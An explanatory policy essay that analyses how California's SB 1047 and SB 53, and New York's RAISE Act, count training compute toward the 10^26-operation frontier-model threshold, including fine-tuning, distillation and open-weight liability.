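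The bill also required less than a strict guarantee. The June 5 text required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The August amendments changed this to "reasonable care", which Calvin explained as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer that tested its model against realistic fine-tuning could have met that standard even if somebody later found a way around its safeguards.

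### The dispute over open-weight models

The rules on derivatives burdened open-weight developers most because, unlike companies that keep their weights private, they cannot decide who fine-tunes their models or withdraw access if something goes wrong. The bill's opponents included the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer.

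Some early critics feared that the shutdown requirement would mean developers needed a way to switch off copies that strangers had downloaded, because the April 8 text defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives on computers within the control of "a person", without specifying which person. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's own possession, and successive amendments limited both the shutdown and incident-reporting duties to models the developer controlled. Mowshowitz agreed that this settled the objection, but he thought the concession undermined the bill's purpose, because nobody can shut down an open-weight model once it has spread.

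The amendments didn't settle the argument about liability. CalChamber told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Foley & Lardner warned that developers who licensed their models would have to ensure that customers could not retrain the models to have hazardous capabilities. The final text also voided any term in a licence or other contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for using its products.

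Mowshowitz replied that ending responsibility at the first bit of fine-tuning would amount to having no rules for open models. A developer could add safeguards that were trivial to remove, publish the weights, and disclaim responsibility for whatever happened next. This is a strong objection to CalChamber's position, particularly given how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the original developer should remain responsible until a model has had $42 million worth of further training.

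The August amendments partly settled the question by limiting critical harms to those the developer had caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, a malicious actor turns a safe model into a highly dangerous one. The original developer would not be liable if that person could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. This limit would have protected developers whose models added little to what was already available, but it would have done less for the developer of the world's most capable open model, since nobody could easily have built an equivalent without it.

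SB 1047 put almost no direct burden on start-ups and academics, as its sponsors stressed. They could spend up to $10 million fine-tuning a covered model without taking on any duties, and Foley & Lardner suggested fine-tuning existing models as an option for companies worried about regulation. Start-ups and academics were still concerned that companies like Meta would release fewer open models. Supporters could reply that the bill prohibited a release only when the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. But an open-weight developer had to judge that risk before publication, for every derivative that anyone might later create, and could not take the model back if the judgment turned out to be wrong.

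## What training does SB 53 count toward 10^26 operations?

According to AGORA's text of the law, SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts computing used for "the original training run" and for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. The law has no separate rules for derivative models.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but their total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

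The answer was less certain under SB 1047. The bill covered a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether a developer's own later training counted toward the total. Its fine-tuning rule would not have settled the question, because it applied only to models built on a covered model, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations was not covered. A developer could have stopped pre-training just short of the threshold, done the rest of the training as reinforcement learning, and argued that the model had never exceeded the threshold.

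### The clause, phrase by phrase

"The original training run" normally means pre-training. The phrase doesn't specify who carried out the run, which matters when a company builds on someone else's model.

SB 53 explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, which avoids the doubt about whether SB 1047's definition of fine-tuning covered it. SB 53 also uses the broad word "computing," which arguably includes the operations used to generate and score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, as well as those used to adjust its weights. The standard formula of six operations per parameter per token would miss much of the generating and scoring.

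SB 53 does not define the catch-all term "other material modifications." It presumably covers changes such as further pre-training on new data or training a text model to handle images.

SB 53 counts later modifications to a model only if "the developer applies" them, so work by others does not add to the developer's total. If a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and someone else trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the company does not become a frontier developer as a result.

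SB 53 counts modifications to a "preceding" model, so a model's total seems to include only the operations used on that model and the ones it was built from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then makes two versions of it, one for coding and one for medicine, using another 1.5 × 10^25 on each. The developer has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, but each version's total is only 9.5 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier model.

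SB 53 counts planned training as well as completed training. A frontier developer includes someone who has begun to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. The company in the opening example would therefore be a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training if it had already planned both stages. If it decided on the reinforcement learning later, it would become a frontier developer when it made that decision.

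Once a model's training passes 10^26 operations, every later version built on its weights is also above the threshold, however small the update. Developers must publish a new transparency report for a later version only if it is a "substantially modified version". Large frontier developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, and must describe in their published frameworks how they decide.

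### When the Legislature added the clause

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the July 8, 2025 draft had no such rule in its definition of a "large developer", which covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists three later sets of amendments, on July 17, September 2 and September 5. The last set probably added the clause. The Assembly's floor analysis of the September 2 version still described a bill about large developers and their foundation models, and the September 5 amendments introduced the "frontier" terms that the clause helps to define.

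The committee's September analysis gives no reason for the clause. The closest entry in its list of changes is "narrowing and refining various definitions", but the clause, if anything, widens the definition.

Another change made on September 5 may explain this one. Under the earlier drafts, a company that trained one model above the threshold became a large developer and had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, whatever the model's size. The September 5 text limited the duties to models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations. Each model's total then mattered much more, because a developer that could leave out its reinforcement learning might have avoided reports on many of its releases.

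### Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data

The clause lists what the total "shall include", so one could argue that other computing counts too. But the total is still the computing with which the model "was trained", and it is hard to read that phrase very broadly.

Small experiments almost certainly don't count toward the 10^26 operations. A developer may run hundreds of them to choose a training method, but their operations don't produce the final model's weights. The same is true of a run the developer abandons. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, finds a fault, and starts again from scratch with 7 × 10^25, the finished model's total is 7 × 10^25.

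The answer is less clear if the company resumes training from a copy saved halfway through the failed run. The operations before that point should count because they shaped the final weights. A regulator could say that the later operations were also part of "the original training run", even though they did not affect those weights.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Producing it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion active parameters would need

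2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations

to write 5 trillion tokens. That is only 4 percent of the threshold. If the developer generated ten times as much text and kept the best tenth, however, the figure would be 4 × 10^25, enough to decide many borderline cases. SB 53 does not mention this work. A developer would say that it was preparing data and not training, while a regulator could answer that it was computing "for" the training run. The developer probably has the better of the argument, since writing a data set is a separate step even when a computer does it.

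### Distillation

Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a large "teacher" model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a smaller "student" with 2 × 10^25. The student may be nearly as capable, but it starts with its own weights, so training it does not appear to be a modification of the teacher, and only the 2 × 10^25 operations would count toward its total. The answer might change if the developer made the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining the rest.

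In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, warned that developers could bypass SB 53 by distilling large models into small ones. He suggested that California may need to count the large model's compute toward the small model's total.

Distillation only partly bypasses the law if the same company trains both models. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model. If it is a large frontier developer, its safety framework must cover the teacher, and it must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. It does not have to publish a transparency report on the student, which is the model the public would use, or report safety incidents that involve only the student. The July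 draft would have required a transparency report on the student because it was a foundation model from a large developer. A different company that distilled the teacher through its public interface, and had trained no frontier model of its own, would have no duties under SB 53.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close the gap but bring in many models that nobody is worried about. Every student of a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model, including a weak one meant to run on a phone. A company distilling a competitor's model also usually wouldn't know how much compute the competitor had used, a difficulty Curl acknowledges.

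New York's original RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That minimum would have exempted the weakest distilled models. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment, replaced that version with one that copies SB 53's counting clause and developer definition almost word for word and has no distillation rule.

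The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review has described the distillation rule as applying alongside a $500 million revenue test, but the amended text contains only the revenue test.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

The hardest case is a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large open-weight model. Curl's example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a Qwen model took more than 10^26 operations to pre-train and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, would Airbnb have developed a frontier model?

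Curl writes that the law seems to count the base model's compute, so Airbnb "might technically qualify as a frontier developer". He relies on the words "pre-training, fine-tuning", which do not appear in the enacted clause. The enacted wording still gives his reading some support, because only the later modifications have to be the developer's own, and "the original training run" could be anyone's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as "cumulative compute" from initial training and later changes.

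However, SB 53 puts its duties on frontier developers, and Curl does not discuss an important phrase in the law's definition of them. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Airbnb used only the computing needed for fine-tuning, perhaps a ten-thousandth of the threshold or less, while Alibaba used the computing that produced Qwen.

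That reading has good support elsewhere in the law. The phrase would be almost pointless if anyone who trained a frontier model further satisfied it. SB 53 also instructs the Department of Technology to keep the term focused on "developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier", which implies that some developers of frontier models are not at the frontier. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's identical definition as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. Fine-tuning does more than that because it changes the weights, but the same reasoning about who used the computing applies.

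A company that downloads a finished model has not used the computing that trained it in any ordinary sense, so counting the original run toward the company's total seems strained. The best argument for counting it is that the phrase refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the counting clause. A regulator could claim that this clause also measures what a person "has used", and therefore includes the original run regardless of who performed it.

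Airbnb might also fall outside the law because a frontier model must be a foundation model, and a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output". A model that Airbnb had retrained to answer customers' questions about bookings might not qualify, though a general assistant built on the same weights would.

Four cases show how the definitions work together if "the person has used" means the firm's own computing. In each one, a firm adds its own training to an open-weight model from an unrelated company, and the result is still a foundation model:

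| Original training | Firm's own training | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the firm a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Probably | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The firm that adds 6 × 10^25 operations would have been a developer under SB 1047, which set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25. SB 53 in effect raises that threshold to 10^26. The case with 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations has the same figures as the example that opened this section, but because two companies did the work, neither has any duties.

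So the definition does much to protect Airbnb, but it raises Curl's opposite concern. He wrote that if the base model's compute doesn't count, application developers such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models, offer products at or near the frontier, and face little oversight.

A corporate group might also try to exploit the wording by having one subsidiary pre-train a model and another do the reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds affiliates together when it measures revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer refers only to the computing power "the person" has used. SB 53 doesn't define "person", whereas SB 1047 and New York's version of the law both define it to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A court could still treat two subsidiaries following one plan as a single developer, but the text would give it little support.

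The business groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, according to the Assembly's analysis of the September 5 text. The Legislature passed the bill without that statement. The duty to report incidents covers a developer's own frontier models, and it is unclear whether a version that someone else has retrained is still one of them. But the developer probably has to consider such versions when it assesses a release, because SB 53 defines deploying a model to include making it available for "modification".

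### Compute that developers don't disclose

Curl points out that Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. If a fine-tuner had to count the base model's training, neither Airbnb nor the state could work out whether the law applied to Airbnb. This is a practical reason to prefer the reading based on what "the person has used", since a company would then need only its own records.

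Those records are still hard to check from outside. The transparency report that SB 53 requires does not have to include training compute. Reinforcement learning makes estimates less accurate, because the total depends on the number and length of the answers the model generated, which an outsider cannot calculate from the model's size and training data. Epoch AI's method of estimating from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, before accounting for the uncertainty from reinforcement learning. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26.

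New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and will publish a list of those that have. The list will make it easier to see which companies accept that they are covered, but it will omit any company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold or pretends to be.

### Who can change the definitions

The July 2025 draft gave this job to the Attorney General, who could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General was to report this to the Legislature but could not add them to the definition. The September 5 amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature from the Department of Technology.

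The department can only propose a change to the definition, although Curl describes it as able to make one. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, could still influence how companies read it by choosing which cases to bring. Curl warns that leaving the meaning of the terms to be settled through enforcement and litigation could mean years of uncertainty.

SB 53 lists five things that the department must take into account:

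- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community, government bodies and others
- how far people can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether they will be covered
- how complex it is to determine who and what is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

Adding the compute used to train a teacher or base model would do badly on the last three, at least when a different company trained that model and kept the figure secret. Counting only a developer's own training is simpler and easier to predict, but it does not close the gaps for distillation and shared training.

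The federal item matters more than the others because the department must align with any definition adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The considerations in the July draft did not include this duty. One such definition could come from *The Frontier Act*, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan. It would define a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the bill's specifications. That definition lacks SB 53's words about what the person has used, so a fine-tuner would have a slightly weaker argument that it is not a frontier developer.

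Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also argues for keeping the states' definitions aligned until there is a federal law, since five or ten different ones would be hard to comply with. One of its examples is a Michigan bill with no compute threshold. The bill would cover companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year and had put at least $5 million into one model. This kind of spending test avoids many disputes about which operations belong to which model, but it brings back the problems of measuring cost.

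Curl proposes a "middle path" in which the department would count a model's cumulative compute but apply the term "frontier developer" only to companies with a substantial AI development business. In his examples, Google and Microsoft would be covered and Airbnb would not. But "substantial" would need a definition, and a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model would still have to find out how much compute had gone into it. California could instead count the base model's compute only when a firm's own training exceeded a lower threshold, as SB 1047 did. Either rule would require an act of the Legislature.

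The California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions through an online form and reviews only those it received before June 1, 2026. Its privacy notice allows it to publish the responses with the senders' names. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 7, 2026; the deadline is January 1, 2027.

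After the comment period closed, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, on November 10. The report treats which companies the law should cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

Eight days later, Newsom's office announced a much broader set of recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the Legislature adopted standards that broad, they would apply even to a company that kept its total under 10^26 operations or built on a model that somebody else had trained.

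New York may be the first state to issue official rules on how to count training operations. From January 2027, an office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act, including the counting clause that New York copied from SB 53. Those regulations would not bind California, but developers and courts there could use them as a detailed interpretation of nearly the same words.
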